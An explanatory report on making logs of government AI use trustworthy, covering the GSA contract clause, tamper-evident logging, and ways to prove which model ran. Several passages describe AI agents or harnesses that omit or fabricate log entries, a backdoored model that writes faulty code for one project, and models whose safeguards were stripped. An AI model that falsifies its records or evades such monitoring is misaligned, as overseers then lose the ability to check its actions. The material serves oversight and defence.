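The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, spent most of 2026 writing such rules into a contract clause. It published the first draft on March 6, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. That draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a license to use AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited a system from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The June draft dropped both terms, according to Pullin and colleagues.

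The final clause took effect on October 19. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a policy that contracting officers can use before the formal rulemaking. It covers purchases of language models and products built on them where the model handles government data. An agency that negotiates a contract outside GSA, as the Department often does, would need to add equivalent terms.

The March draft gave the government ownership of everything it typed into the system and everything the system produced, and expressly defined outputs to include metadata and logs. The supplier could use this material only to perform the contract, to support the system, or for another purpose the contracting officer approved in writing. The June draft kept the government's ownership. Under terms like these, a developer probably could not use a log on its own servers to prove that an agency had broken the usage policy,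 unless the agency agreed or a court ordered it.

The drafts also left unclear which technical records counted as government data. They excluded data such as processing times, but only if it revealed no "government usage context", a phrase neither draft defined. Tillipman objected that the contractor would be the first to decide whether data met this test, inside its own systems, and that nothing in the June draft required it to record the decision. GSA then added a definition close to one she had proposed. It covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026) reports that Tillipman welcomed the addition but said much work remained. A developer and an agency could reduce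 the remaining doubt by listing the log's fields and marking each as protected or not.

GSA kept tight limits on who may look at the data. The March draft called for "eyes off" handling, under which the supplier's staff could read government data only when strictly necessary to run the system or respond to an incident. The draft also required the supplier to log and justify each access and show the log to the government. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause allows access by cloud hosts, support firms and similar companies "only to the extent necessary" for the contract. The clause also requires a summary of recorded access by human reviewers.

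That summary has to cover the system's intermediate actions, the sources it retrieved, and its routing decisions, meaning which model it chose for each request. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) notes that this requirement applies only where the system performs and records those functions. The supplier must provide the summary through a documented software interface, together with an administrative audit trail. Under the clause, the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but it could still show that a product had switched to a cheaper model without telling the user.

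Under the March draft, a supplier had 72 hours to report a confirmed or suspected security incident to the contracting officer and the government's cybersecurity agency. It also had to preserve the relevant logs for at least 90 days and send daily updates until it had resolved the incident. The June draft kept these terms. The final clause includes a broader duty to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

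These reports all go from the supplier to the government. A developer that wants an agency to report its own breaches of the usage policy would have to negotiate that duty, perhaps with the same 72-hour deadline.

Ninety days is also short for a dispute over use. A 90-day period for logs from the Venezuela operation of January 3 would have ended on April 3, five days before the D.C. Circuit first ruled in Anthropic's case.

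Deletion could cause more trouble than incident reports. At the end of a contract, the final clause requires the supplier to permanently delete government data, along with copies, backups and "derivatives", unless the government directs otherwise in writing. The supplier must also document the deletion. This protects the agency's secrets, but a supplier could have to destroy its evidence just after an angry termination, when a lawsuit is most likely. The contract should suspend deletion as soon as either side gives notice of a dispute. It should also state that a hash is not a derivative, so the developer may keep its hashes.

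### What an agency may not delete

The agency, by contrast, faces legal pressure to keep records. The Federal Records Act covers recorded information that an agency makes or receives in doing public business and that is worth preserving as evidence of its activities. A standard contract clause, *Records Management* (2023), applies this definition to contractors who handle such records in any medium. An agency may destroy a federal record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved.

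Some requests to a model are trivial, such as asking it to shorten an email, and the retention schedules let agencies discard short-lived material quickly. A request that shaped a decision about whom to investigate is much more likely to be a record worth keeping. Keeping everything for one fixed period is simpler than sorting a million requests a day by importance, which would be expensive and would give the agency many chances to discard the wrong ones.

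Six years after the contract ends would be a sensible minimum for keeping the invented agency's log, the same as for the transcript in escrow. Privacy is a fair objection, because a log of surveillance requests contains personal data about residents. The agency could partly address this by encrypting the text after the first year and requiring two officials to approve each search. When the former employee makes the allegation, the developer should send a preservation notice the same day, and the agency should stop all scheduled deletion for that office.

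### When the talk moves elsewhere

The most serious weakness of a log is that people can stop using the system it covers. This proved very expensive for banks, whose compliance departments archived email and office chat under rule 17a-4 and similar rules while many staff discussed business by text message and WhatsApp on personal phones.

In December 2021 JPMorgan's securities arm agreed to pay $125 million to the SEC, and the bank paid another $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. The SEC found that employees had used unrecorded channels from at least 2018 to late 2020, including managing directors and supervisors whose job was to enforce the policy. Because those messages were missing, the firm had also given SEC investigators incomplete answers.

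The practice was common. In September 2022 the SEC and the CFTC fined a group of Wall Street firms more than $1.8 billion in total, of which the SEC imposed about $1.1 billion. Eight large banks paid the SEC $125 million each. By early 2025, the SEC had fined more than 100 firms a total of more than $2 billion, and the CFTC's penalties had passed $1 billion.

The regulators penalized the missing records themselves, much as the invented contract would penalize unexplained requests, and in most cases did not have to show that the messages concealed fraud. Many staff probably used WhatsApp because their clients did and because it was easier than the approved software. Fines cannot recover deleted messages, but Qatalyst Partners paid no penalty in 2024 after reporting and correcting its own failures, which gave other firms a reason to come forward while some messages still existed.

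Government officials have the same habits. In March 2025 Hegseth and other senior officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a private messaging app, with some messages set to delete themselves. US law already requires officials who use a personal messaging account for government business to copy the message to an official account, or forward it there within 20 days, but it relies largely on the officials themselves to comply.

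At the invented agency, an analyst who wanted to avoid the log could run a freely available model on an unmonitored computer, or ask a colleague in another office to do the work. The contract can require every model on a covered project to use the same logging system, but the developer cannot practically enforce this on another company's model. The developer can make evasion less tempting by keeping the logged system fast and easy to use. Auditors should look for an office whose requests fall sharply while its output of reports stays the same, and ask its staff what they are using instead.

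## Making a log that cannot be changed unnoticed

The daily hashes that the invented developer holds would expose a later change to the agency's log, but a judge would need the whole day's file to check even one disputed request. Separate daily hashes also give no quick way to confirm that this month's log still contains everything in last month's. Cryptographers have solved both problems, and the web already relies on their solution.

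### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on recording the work of AI agents, traces the method to Haber and Stornetta, who used it in 1991 to date documents.

Suppose a log has five entries and an administrator changes a name in entry 3. The hash of entry 3 changes, but entry 4 still contains the old one, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find a mismatch. The administrator can hide the mismatch by putting the new hash into entry 4, but that changes the hash of entry 4, so entry 5 must be updated too, and so on to the end of the log. A computer could probably update a day's 1,000,000 entries this way in under a minute.

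A hash chain gives little protection until a copy of its latest hash is outside the custodian's control, where the administrator can't change it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do. The system numbers every log entry and lets operators copy the latest hash to outside storage. Without that copy, someone with full privileges could rewrite the entire log and nobody could tell.

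Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (*Agent Flight Recorder*, 2026) tested a hash chain by tampering with a log of 10,000 agent actions at ten positions. The chain revealed every edit except the one to the final entry, because no later entry contained that entry's hash.

Hash chains are also an inefficient way to prove that a single entry is in the log. To show a judge that entry 400,000 is in a day's log of a million entries, the agency would have to supply the hashes of the 600,000 entries after it, or about 19 MB at 32 bytes per hash.

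### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs instead of in a line. The tree below has eight log entries at the bottom. Each label above them is a hash, and "1–4" is the hash that covers entries 1 to 4.

```
                 tree head
               /           \
           1–4               5–8
          /   \             /   \
       1–2     3–4       5–6     7–8
       / \     / \       / \     / \
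      1   2   3   4     5   6   7   8
```

The software hashes each entry. It then joins the hashes of entries 1 and 2 and hashes the result to get hash 1–2. It does the same with the other pairs, and repeats this up the tree until one hash is left. The agency signs and dates this last hash, called the tree head. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the tree head.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. To prove that entry 3 is there, the agency gives the judge the entry and three hashes: 4, 1–2 and 5–8. The judge hashes entry 3, then computes:

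3–4 = hash of (3, 4)

1–4 = hash of (1–2, 3–4)

tree head = hash of (1–4, 5–8)

If the result matches the tree head that the developer received at the time, entry 3 was in the log and nobody has changed it since. The judge learns nothing about the text of the other seven entries. The agency could pass off a false entry 3 only by finding two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do with a modern hash function.

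The hashes of entries 1 and 2, joined together, are 64 bytes of data, so someone could try to present them as a log entry. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) prevents this by putting one fixed byte in front of an entry before hashing it, and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log contains the whole of an older one. Suppose the log had six entries on Monday and has eight on Tuesday. Monday's tree head was made by hashing together the hashes for entries 1–4 and 5–6. On Tuesday the agency supplies the hashes for 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The developer combines the first two and checks that they give Monday's head. It then combines 5–6 with 7–8 to get 5–8, combines 1–4 with 5–8, and checks that the result is Tuesday's head. If the agency had altered entry 2 overnight, no hash it could supply for 1–4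 would produce both heads.

Merkle proofs stay small because each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty levels can hold 1,048,576 entries, so the agency can prove that one request is among a day's 1,000,000 with 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A single tree that grew for six years would hold about 2.2 billion entries, and a proof would need 32 hashes, or 1,024 bytes.

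Such a log also needs little computing power. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a design of this type that handled more than 1,750 entries a second, while the agency averages about 12. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a typical delay of 48 millionths of a second per action with their full system, which would total 48 seconds over a day's requests.

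### Certificate Transparency

Websites have used Merkle trees on a very large scale for more than a decade. A website certificate is a signed file that a browser uses to confirm it has reached the real site. Companies called certification authorities issue these files, and any authority that a browser trusts can issue one for any site. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar, forged a certificate for Google, and used it to impersonate Gmail to users in Iran. In response, a team at Google developed Certificate Transparency in 2013, a system of public logs that list the certificates authorities issue.

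An authority submits each certificate to a log and gets back a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate. Chrome's policy gives the log 24 hours to do so. Chrome, Safari and Firefox reject certificates that lack these timestamps, and a browser may require timestamps from at least two independent logs. People called monitors download the logs, check that nobody has removed anything, and look for certificates that a site's owner did not request.

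Cloudflare (2025), an internet company that runs some of the logs, reports that they had recorded more than 17 billion certificates by April 2025. One of its logs received about six million submissions a day, six times the invented agency's traffic. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* reports that many logs contain over two billion certificates, roughly what the agency would collect in six years.

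Certificate Transparency also shows that these logs can be fragile. A single bit flipped by faulty hardware or a cosmic ray has been enough to corrupt a log's output and make browsers stop trusting it. A government and a developer would need a more lenient rule, because a failing disk could cause a mismatch that looks like tampering. Their contract could let the agency restart the log after such a fault if an auditor examines the damaged copy first.

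In September 2025 the logs showed that Fina, a Croatian authority, had issued twelve certificates covering 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's authorization. Cloudflare uses that address for a service that looks up website addresses for millions of devices. After a post on a technology forum, Zhang (2025) gave the details in *Incident Report*, sent to a public mailing list on September 3, and noted that three of the certificates were still valid. Fina revoked them the next day. It said it had entered the wrong address during internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

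The first of the twelve certificates dated from February 2024, so the evidence had been public for 18 months before anyone raised the alarm. Cloudflare runs a service that warns its customers about such certificates, but it admits in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that its own alerts did not work for numerical addresses and that it received too many notices to review by hand. It also misfiled two private reports that week. The developer could easily make the same mistake by collecting tree heads for years and never checking them.

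The discovery was also partly luck. Most software that uses 1.1.1.1 directly accepts unlogged certificates, so Fina could have issued certificates that worked with that software without logging them. Logging catches as much as it does because browsers reject unlogged certificates, which gives certificate authorities a strong reason to log everything they issue.

### Two versions of one log

A dishonest custodian could keep two versions of a log. Suppose the agency shows its auditor a version with all eight entries and sends the developer the tree head of a version without entry 3. Each version is internally consistent, so both readers' proofs are valid. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that this trick can defeat Certificate Transparency's checks, and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

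The simplest remedy is for readers to compare tree heads. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for records of conversations with AI models. The user and the company running the model both sign a hash covering all the user's conversations, and the user's phone and laptop exchange these signed hashes directly. If the company has given the two devices conflicting versions, its signatures on both versions prove that it did so.

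Witnesses do the same job more systematically. A witness is an independent party that keeps a record of the last tree head it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. The witness never sees the entries. For the agency's six-year log, the proof would be about 1 KB. The developer would accept a tree head only if enough witnesses had signed it.

The number of witnesses and the number of signatures required determine how many witnesses the agency would have to corrupt to get two conflicting heads approved. With three witnesses and two signatures required, one dishonest witness is enough, because that witness can sign both heads while each of the others signs one. With four witnesses and three signatures required, any two groups of three share at least two members, so the agency would have to corrupt two. It could still publish if one witness was offline.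 The four might be the agency's inspector general, the cloud host, a university and a court registry.

A public blockchain can also serve as a witness, since anyone can read it and nobody can easily rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues created a second version of a log at ten points. Comparing the log with hashes published on a blockchain revealed all ten forks, while a hash chain and a Merkle tree revealed none. The researchers estimated that publishing a thousand hashes would cost $2.30. They recommend blockchains mainly for parties who have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. A government and its supplier can name witnesses in their contract, and the government would probably prefer that to a permanent public record of its logging.

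### Publishing a tree head from a classified network

The agency can give the developer a signed tree head every night without revealing any of the log. At midnight the software computes the head of the whole log. A security officer checks that the file has the agreed format (a 32-byte hash, the number of entries, the date and a signature) and releases it from the network. The developer and the witnesses store it. To let them also check consistency each night, the agency must release the proof, which is a short list of hashes.

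In a dispute, a cleared judge can recompute the head for each day and compare it with the developer's copy. If the heads first differ on March 14, somebody has changed an entry from that day. The developer learns that the log is unreliable, and from what date, without reading any requests. If only one request matters, the judge needs just that entry and its inclusion proof.

Even a tree head reveals how busy the agency was, because it includes the number of entries. A sudden rise in that number might coincide with a military operation. A late head suggests an outage, and a missing one on a public holiday suggests that the office was closed.

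The agency could hide its volume of requests by adding dummy entries to bring every day's total to 1,500,000, and move to 3,000,000 if a day's traffic ever exceeded that. Each dummy would contain the word "padding" and a random string, so that an auditor inside the network could check that it was not a real request in disguise. A fixed schedule hides working hours, because the software publishes at midnight even if nobody sent a request. Padding prevents the developer from comparing the number of entries with the cloud host's count of responses, so the auditor has to do that instead.

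Like the sealed transcript in escrow, each real entry also needs a random string so that nobody can guess a short request from its hash.

Security officials may worry that a spy could use the tree head to send messages. A spy who tried about a million variations of the day's last entry could choose the first 20 bits of the head, enough to encode a six-digit number. The security office can prevent this by adding its own random string at the last step, when the spy can no longer change anything.

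### What the hashes cannot prove

A matching tree head, like any matching hash, does not prove that the log is complete or that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated both gaps with AI agents that write computer code. The program that runs such an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and records what happened. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

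Records can also be incomplete by accident. When a model sent several tool requests at once, a widely used harness called SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This and one similar problem left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 ordinary runs, though the records looked orderly. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote them.

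Applying better cryptography to the same log would not reveal an action that the agent left out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof using two hypothetical versions of the same month. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log, hashes and signatures are identical in both cases, so any test that reads only this log must give the same answer both times and cannot establish that every email had approval.

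Zhao's proof assumes that the party under examination can omit an action without affecting any other record. The remedies for omission all aim to make that assumption false by creating a second record that the party does not control.

### Remedies for omitted entries

For each request, the analyst can keep a signed receipt from the log with the entry's number, time and hash. If the entry later disappears, the receipt proves that it existed. Newer certificate logs work roughly this way. They wait a second or two until a certificate is in the log, then return a timestamp that includes its position.

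Suppose the agency has removed 100 of a day's million entries, and the auditor collects receipts for a random 2 percent of requests. The auditor would have about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one missing entry. But removals would not be random. If a whole office were breaking the contract, its analysts would have little reason to keep their receipts, so the software should automatically send a copy of each receipt to the inspector general.

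The receipt can also come from whatever system the model contacts. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a record of it and publish the record in encrypted form. At the invented agency, the phone database could do this for every search. If another office runs the database, the surveillance team could not easily suppress the receipts, which would be good evidence of bulk searches. But if someone pastes a list into the request and the model works from that, it contacts no database and there is no receipt. Figuera also concedes that services have little reason to take part, and that none did in 2026.

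Incomplete search results can also mislead an auditor. If the auditor asks for every entry from one office, the custodian could return ten of twenty, each with a valid inclusion proof. Figuera suggests several remedies, such as having the log's operator sign a statement that the results are complete. The most reliable is for the auditor to copy the entire log and search the copy, which is practical for the agency at 10 GB a day.

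The software that runs the model can use a counter to number each response, record that number in the log entry, and sign the total at midnight. If the log has fewer entries than the total, gaps in the numbering show which ones are missing. The counter has to survive restarts, and each copy of the model needs its own. An administrator could still replace the software or run an extra copy with no counter, so this remedy depends on knowing which software is running. Special hardware can help establish that.

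The agency could get some of the protection that browsers provide for certificates by refusing to use unlogged responses. The prime contractor's product could be set to display only responses that come with a valid receipt. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) outlines a similar check, in which the server running the model compares its inputs and outputs with a Merkle tree of logged requests. A trusted logging device holds the key that signs the hashes. The paper is about stopping thieves from smuggling out a model's weights. It assumes complete logging, because the check would miss outputs that leave through an unmonitored channel.

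The most direct approach is to have a second writer keep a full record. Dai and colleagues logged, from outside the harness, all traffic between the harness and the model and every program the agent started. They then compared this log with the harness's own record, treating items missing from the harness's record as omissions and items found only there as fabrications. The comparison exposed all 28 false records that had passed the hash chain's check.

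In a later test, Dai and colleagues fixed the rules for comparison before the runs began. The method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The model provider's own copies of the 708 exchanges matched the outside record exactly. An AI model acting as an attacker, with full knowledge of the rules, found that it could repeat a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record undetected. The team closed this gap by changing one line of code. All these tasks lasted seven minutes or less, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a busy government network.

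The invented developer has no copies of exchanges on the classified network, so the second writer would have to be the cloud host or the inspector general. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues that an append-only log still requires trust in its operator if it stays within that operator's systems. A second log run by the same administrators would therefore add very little.

Computing time and billing are cruder checks for missing requests. Suppose each response takes an average of 1.5 seconds on one chip, so a million responses take about 417 chip-hours. If the cloud host can measure this to within 3 percent, the margin of error is about 30,000 requests. A hundred missing requests would be undetectable, but the requests needed to process a whole city's phone records might be noticed if they were missing. Bills based on the exact amount of text processed would be more precise,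 provided the host produces them from its own measurements.

Work on verifying treaties relies heavily on this kind of accounting. Scher and Thiergart describe a data center that accounts for its chips' activity and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run. Baker and colleagues suggest power meters and devices that intercept the data passing between chips as independent checks, although much of this technology does not exist yet. The accounting works for training because large models take an enormous amount of computing to train. It is a much weaker check on compliance with a usage policy, since an office could profile more than 200 residents with a few minutes of computing.

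The best combination for the agency is probably a counter in the serving software, automatic receipts to the inspector general, and a separate count by the cloud host. To hide a request, someone would have to defeat all three on the same day.

### Dates and stolen keys

A date inside a log entry comes from the agency's own clock, which an administrator can change. The tree head gives better evidence, because if the developer received a head on March 14, every entry it covers existed by then. A timestamping authority can provide the same evidence by signing the hash together with the time, using the standard format RFC 3161. Both methods prove only the latest time the entry could have been written, not when the analyst sent the request.

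If the agency publishes a head once a day, it has up to 24 hours to alter an entry before anyone outside holds a hash that covers it. Publishing more often shortens this period but reveals more about the agency's activity. The agency can avoid this tradeoff by giving the inspector general a head every ten minutes, inside the network, and releasing one to the developer each night. Then only about 7,000 entries can be altered unnoticed at any time. An agency that wanted more time could delay its heads, so the contract should treat a late head as a failure to report.

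A thief who stole the agency's signing key could sign false tree heads, but could not change the heads other people already held. Deciding which signatures to trust after the theft is harder, because a thief can put any date on a forged record. Figuera would therefore ignore the signer's date and use the time an independent log received the record. If the agency cancels a key on March 10, records the log received before then remain valid and later ones do not. Records forged and logged between the theft and March 10 would still count as valid, which is a good reason to report a theft quickly.

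Xing and colleagues describe an older protection called forward integrity, under which someone who steals today's key still cannot change yesterday's entries unnoticed. The software regularly derives a new key from the old one and then destroys the old one.

If a tree head later proves embarrassing, an agency might also claim that a thief signed it. The contract could set a deadline for such claims, say seven days, after which the agency has to accept the tree head as its own.

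### Deleting text from a permanent log

Privacy law or a security cleanup may require the agency to delete a request, but removing an entry from a Merkle tree changes the tree head. The usual solution is to store the text outside the tree. The software encrypts each request with its own key, and the log entry contains only the hash of the text. To delete the request, staff destroy the key and the encrypted text. The hash remains in the tree, so the old proofs still work.

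*aiAuthZ* uses this method. It clears the encrypted text after a set period but never removes the entry, and it records the deletion as a new entry. *VCT* similarly replaces a deleted conversation with a record of its deletion, which preserves evidence of the account's hash before the deletion.

Deleting text by destroying its key is easy to get wrong. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, the software derives the key for each action from a key shared by the whole batch. Destroying only the individual key achieves nothing, because anyone with the batch key can recompute it. Staff must also destroy the random string that the software hashed with the text, or someone could test guesses at the text against the remaining hash. The time, user and project may stay in the log, and Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this type of deletion satisfies European privacy law.

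The recorded deletions also help an auditor spot abuse. If one office deleted 5 percent of its requests and the others deleted almost none, the auditor could ask the official who approved the deletions to explain them.

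## Proving which model ran

Even a complete and unaltered log can record the wrong model, because the version field contains whatever the serving software writes there. Both sides have reasons to check which model ran. The government worries that an update will contain undisclosed changes. That concern was the part of the Department's case against Anthropic that survived longest. The developer worries that the agency has removed the model's safeguards, perhaps by retraining it on a few thousand examples, or has moved a copy to a network that the contract does not cover.

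Commercial customers already have this problem. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, in which 11 produced outputs statistically incompatible with the original weights. Some differences are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

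### Hashing and testing each delivery

The simplest check uses the hash of the weights. The developer computes it before delivery, the agency computes it again once the file is inside the classified network, and both sign a short record with the hash, the version name and the date. At 1 GB a second, hashing a 400 GB file takes about seven minutes.

New standing instructions or a looser filter could change the model's behavior without changing the weights, so the signed record should also cover the instructions, the filters, the serving software and its settings. The agency or its cloud host may quantize the weights, which means rounding them to fewer bits so that the model runs faster. Quantizing produces a file with a different hash, so the parties should sign the hash of the file that the servers actually load.

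Before signing, the agency tests the model. Under the Claude pattern, the cloud providers and the Department already do this. The two sides should agree on prompts and passing scores in advance, run the old and new versions side by side, and keep every response so that the results are useful in a later dispute. The agency should also keep some of its own prompts secret so the developer cannot train the model to pass. The developer will want a test of the safeguards, say 500 requests that the model ought to refuse. A drop from 490 refusals at delivery to 300 in the copy in use a year later would show that someone had changed the model or its safeguards.

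The parties repeat all of this at each update, and the developer adds a signed list of what it changed and why. The agency keeps the previous version so that it can switch back if needed and an auditor can re-run old requests on the model that answered them.

A matching hash proves that the file on the server is the one the developer delivered, but not that the file was safe. Suppose a developer had trained a model to write sound code except when the prompt mentioned one particular project. The faulty weights would still have a valid hash, and the acceptance tests would probably miss the fault. No known method of inspecting weights can rule this out. If the fault is later discovered, the signed hash does help to assign blame, because it lets investigators check whether the fault was in the file the developer delivered or only in the agency's copy.

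An administrator could also show an auditor the correct file while the servers load a different one. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation begins when a server starts up. A security chip hashes each piece of software before it runs, starting with the firmware, then the operating system, then the program that serves the model. The chip combines these hashes into a running measurement that software can add to but cannot reset without restarting the machine. The serving program, which the chip has now measured, hashes the weights as it loads them and adds that hash to the measurement.

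To check the server, an auditor sends it a random number. The chip returns a report containing the number and the measurement, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The random number stops anyone from replaying an earlier report. The auditor verifies the signature, then compares the measurement with the one that the agreed software and weights should produce.

The same measurement can control where a model runs. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes a scheme in which a server releases decryption keys only to machines whose start-up measurement matches. Anthropic published the scheme with the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025 and called it an early sketch. If the developer delivered encrypted weights under such a scheme, a copy taken to an unapproved machine would be useless. But whoever runs the key server can withhold the keys at the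 next restart, so a developer that ran it would have the off switch that the Department feared. The key server should therefore be inside the classified network, and adding a machine to the approved list should require the inspector general's approval.

Physical access to the hardware seriously weakens attestation. According to noze, Nvidia excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from the threats its H100 chips protect against. Researchers with physical access to secure hardware have extracted secrets from it, and a person who obtains a chip's signing key can produce valid reports about software that never ran. A company renting cloud servers relies on the cloud host's guards to keep such people out. On a classified network, the government owns the machines or at least controls the building, so the party the developer wants to check has years of unsupervised access. Scher and Thiergart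 also doubt that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

The agency has no reason to attack its own servers, so it can still rely on attestation to catch a contractor or an intruder. For the developer, a good attestation report is decent evidence that no ordinary administrator has swapped the model, but weak evidence against a deception approved by the agency's leaders. Numbered seals on the server cabinets would help a little, if the inspector general checks them. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, since everything else depends on its keys and firmware, as *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out.

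### Re-running logged requests

An auditor can rerun a sample of logged requests on a trusted copy of the agreed model and compare the responses, which avoids relying on the agency's hardware. The auditor needs security clearance, a few chips of its own, and weights whose hash matches the signed record. For agent tasks, the auditor feeds in the search results from the log instead of repeating the searches.

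The comparison is difficult because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, if a chip that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s together first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. A real chip keeps more digits but adds thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests it is handling at once.

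These rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token (a word or part of a word) a model writes next when two are almost equally likely. The model writes one token at a time, so everything after that may differ too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

One way around this is to compare the model's internal numbers and allow for small differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves the 128 largest values in the model's last layer after every 32 tokens, because rounding disturbs large values least. The auditor recomputes these values and checks that they are close enough to the saved ones. The method made no errors in tests that varied the chips, the model, the prompt and the numerical precision, and it detected a short hidden instruction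 to praise tacos. On a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), saving the values took 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking them took 81 milliseconds.

The saved values take up 258 bytes per 32 tokens. If the invented agency's responses average 500 tokens, that comes to about 4 GB a day, less than half the size of the log. Checking a response is much faster than generating it because the auditor already has the whole response and can process all its tokens together. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports using TOPLOC in a real training project to check work from untrusted computers up to 100 times faster than they generated it.

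TOPLOC's perfect score is less reassuring for a developer worried about safeguards, because a little extra training may be enough to remove a refusal, and Ong and colleagues warn that such small changes are much harder to detect than a different model. A provider could also write a response with a cheaper model and then run the text through the agreed model to get the right values, so the method does not prove that the agreed model generated the text.

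Karvonen and colleagues check the choice of words directly. Models usually pick among likely tokens at random, and the random choices follow from a starting number called a seed. If the log includes the seed, the auditor can predict nearly every token (more than 98 percent matched in their tests). At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, they could reliably detect a model quantized to 4 bits from 300 tokens of output, but needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, compression of the model's working memory. An auditor who tested one batch a day at that rate would get three or four false alarms a year, so the contract should treat a failed check as a reason to test again.

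Mixing types of chips made small changes harder to detect. With one of the three models, the researchers at first could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness when the honest runs came from two kinds of chip, because the honest results already varied so much. Scoring the tokens differently or using matching hardware restored most of the method's accuracy.

It may be possible to eliminate the rounding problem. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, re-ran models on Nvidia chips and got bit-identical results when the runs used the same chip type, software versions, precision, division of work among chips and number of simultaneous requests. The exceptions were a few older routines for quantized models. Of these conditions, only the number of simultaneous requests changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra number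 per step. The content of the other requests made no difference, so an auditor could replace them with meaningless text. Cankaya also wrote software that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, although most of its tests covered single layers of one small model.

Some operators instead make their software add numbers in a fixed order. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, now offer this. An early version reduced a server's speed by about 20 percent, according to Cankaya.

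Exact matching would suit the agency because it controls its own hardware. For each response, it could log a plain 32-byte hash of the model's final numbers, which would add only 32 MB a day. An auditor could then detect even slight retraining if it changed those numbers. The software must record each hash before the auditor picks which requests to check, or the agency could compute correct hashes for only those requests. Under the earlier assumption of 1.5 seconds of computing per response, re-running 1,000 requests a day would occupy one chip for 25 minutes, or somewhat longer if the auditor has to reproduce the original batches. These checks would not reveal a request missing from the log, or a stripped copy of the model on an unmonitored server.

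### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. For an AI model, the statement is that weights with a known fingerprint produced a particular response to a particular request. The server has to do a great deal of extra arithmetic to build the proof, but the checker doesn't need to have the weights or trust the hardware.

These proofs have become much faster. Earlier systems took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published on November 2, presents FlashProve, which proves responses from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion per token. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second on one H100 chip and that each proof is about 18.8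 MB. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times what it takes to run the model.

Sable, a rival system, takes 92.5 seconds on one chip to prove 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model, which is 41 to 50 times as long as computing them. Each proof costs 6.4 cents. If each of the invented agency's requests ran to 4,096 tokens, proving all of them would take about 1,070 chips running around the clock and cost $64,000 a day. Proving a random 1,000 would cost $64 and keep one chip busy for slightly more than a day.

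A "proof of inference" may cover only part of a model's response. By default, FlashProve checks a single token, the one most likely to follow a stretch of text, and it does not check random choices among tokens. Sable covers the whole response, including the random choices, but it is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that it would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, which would take about 20 days at 1,000 proofs a day.

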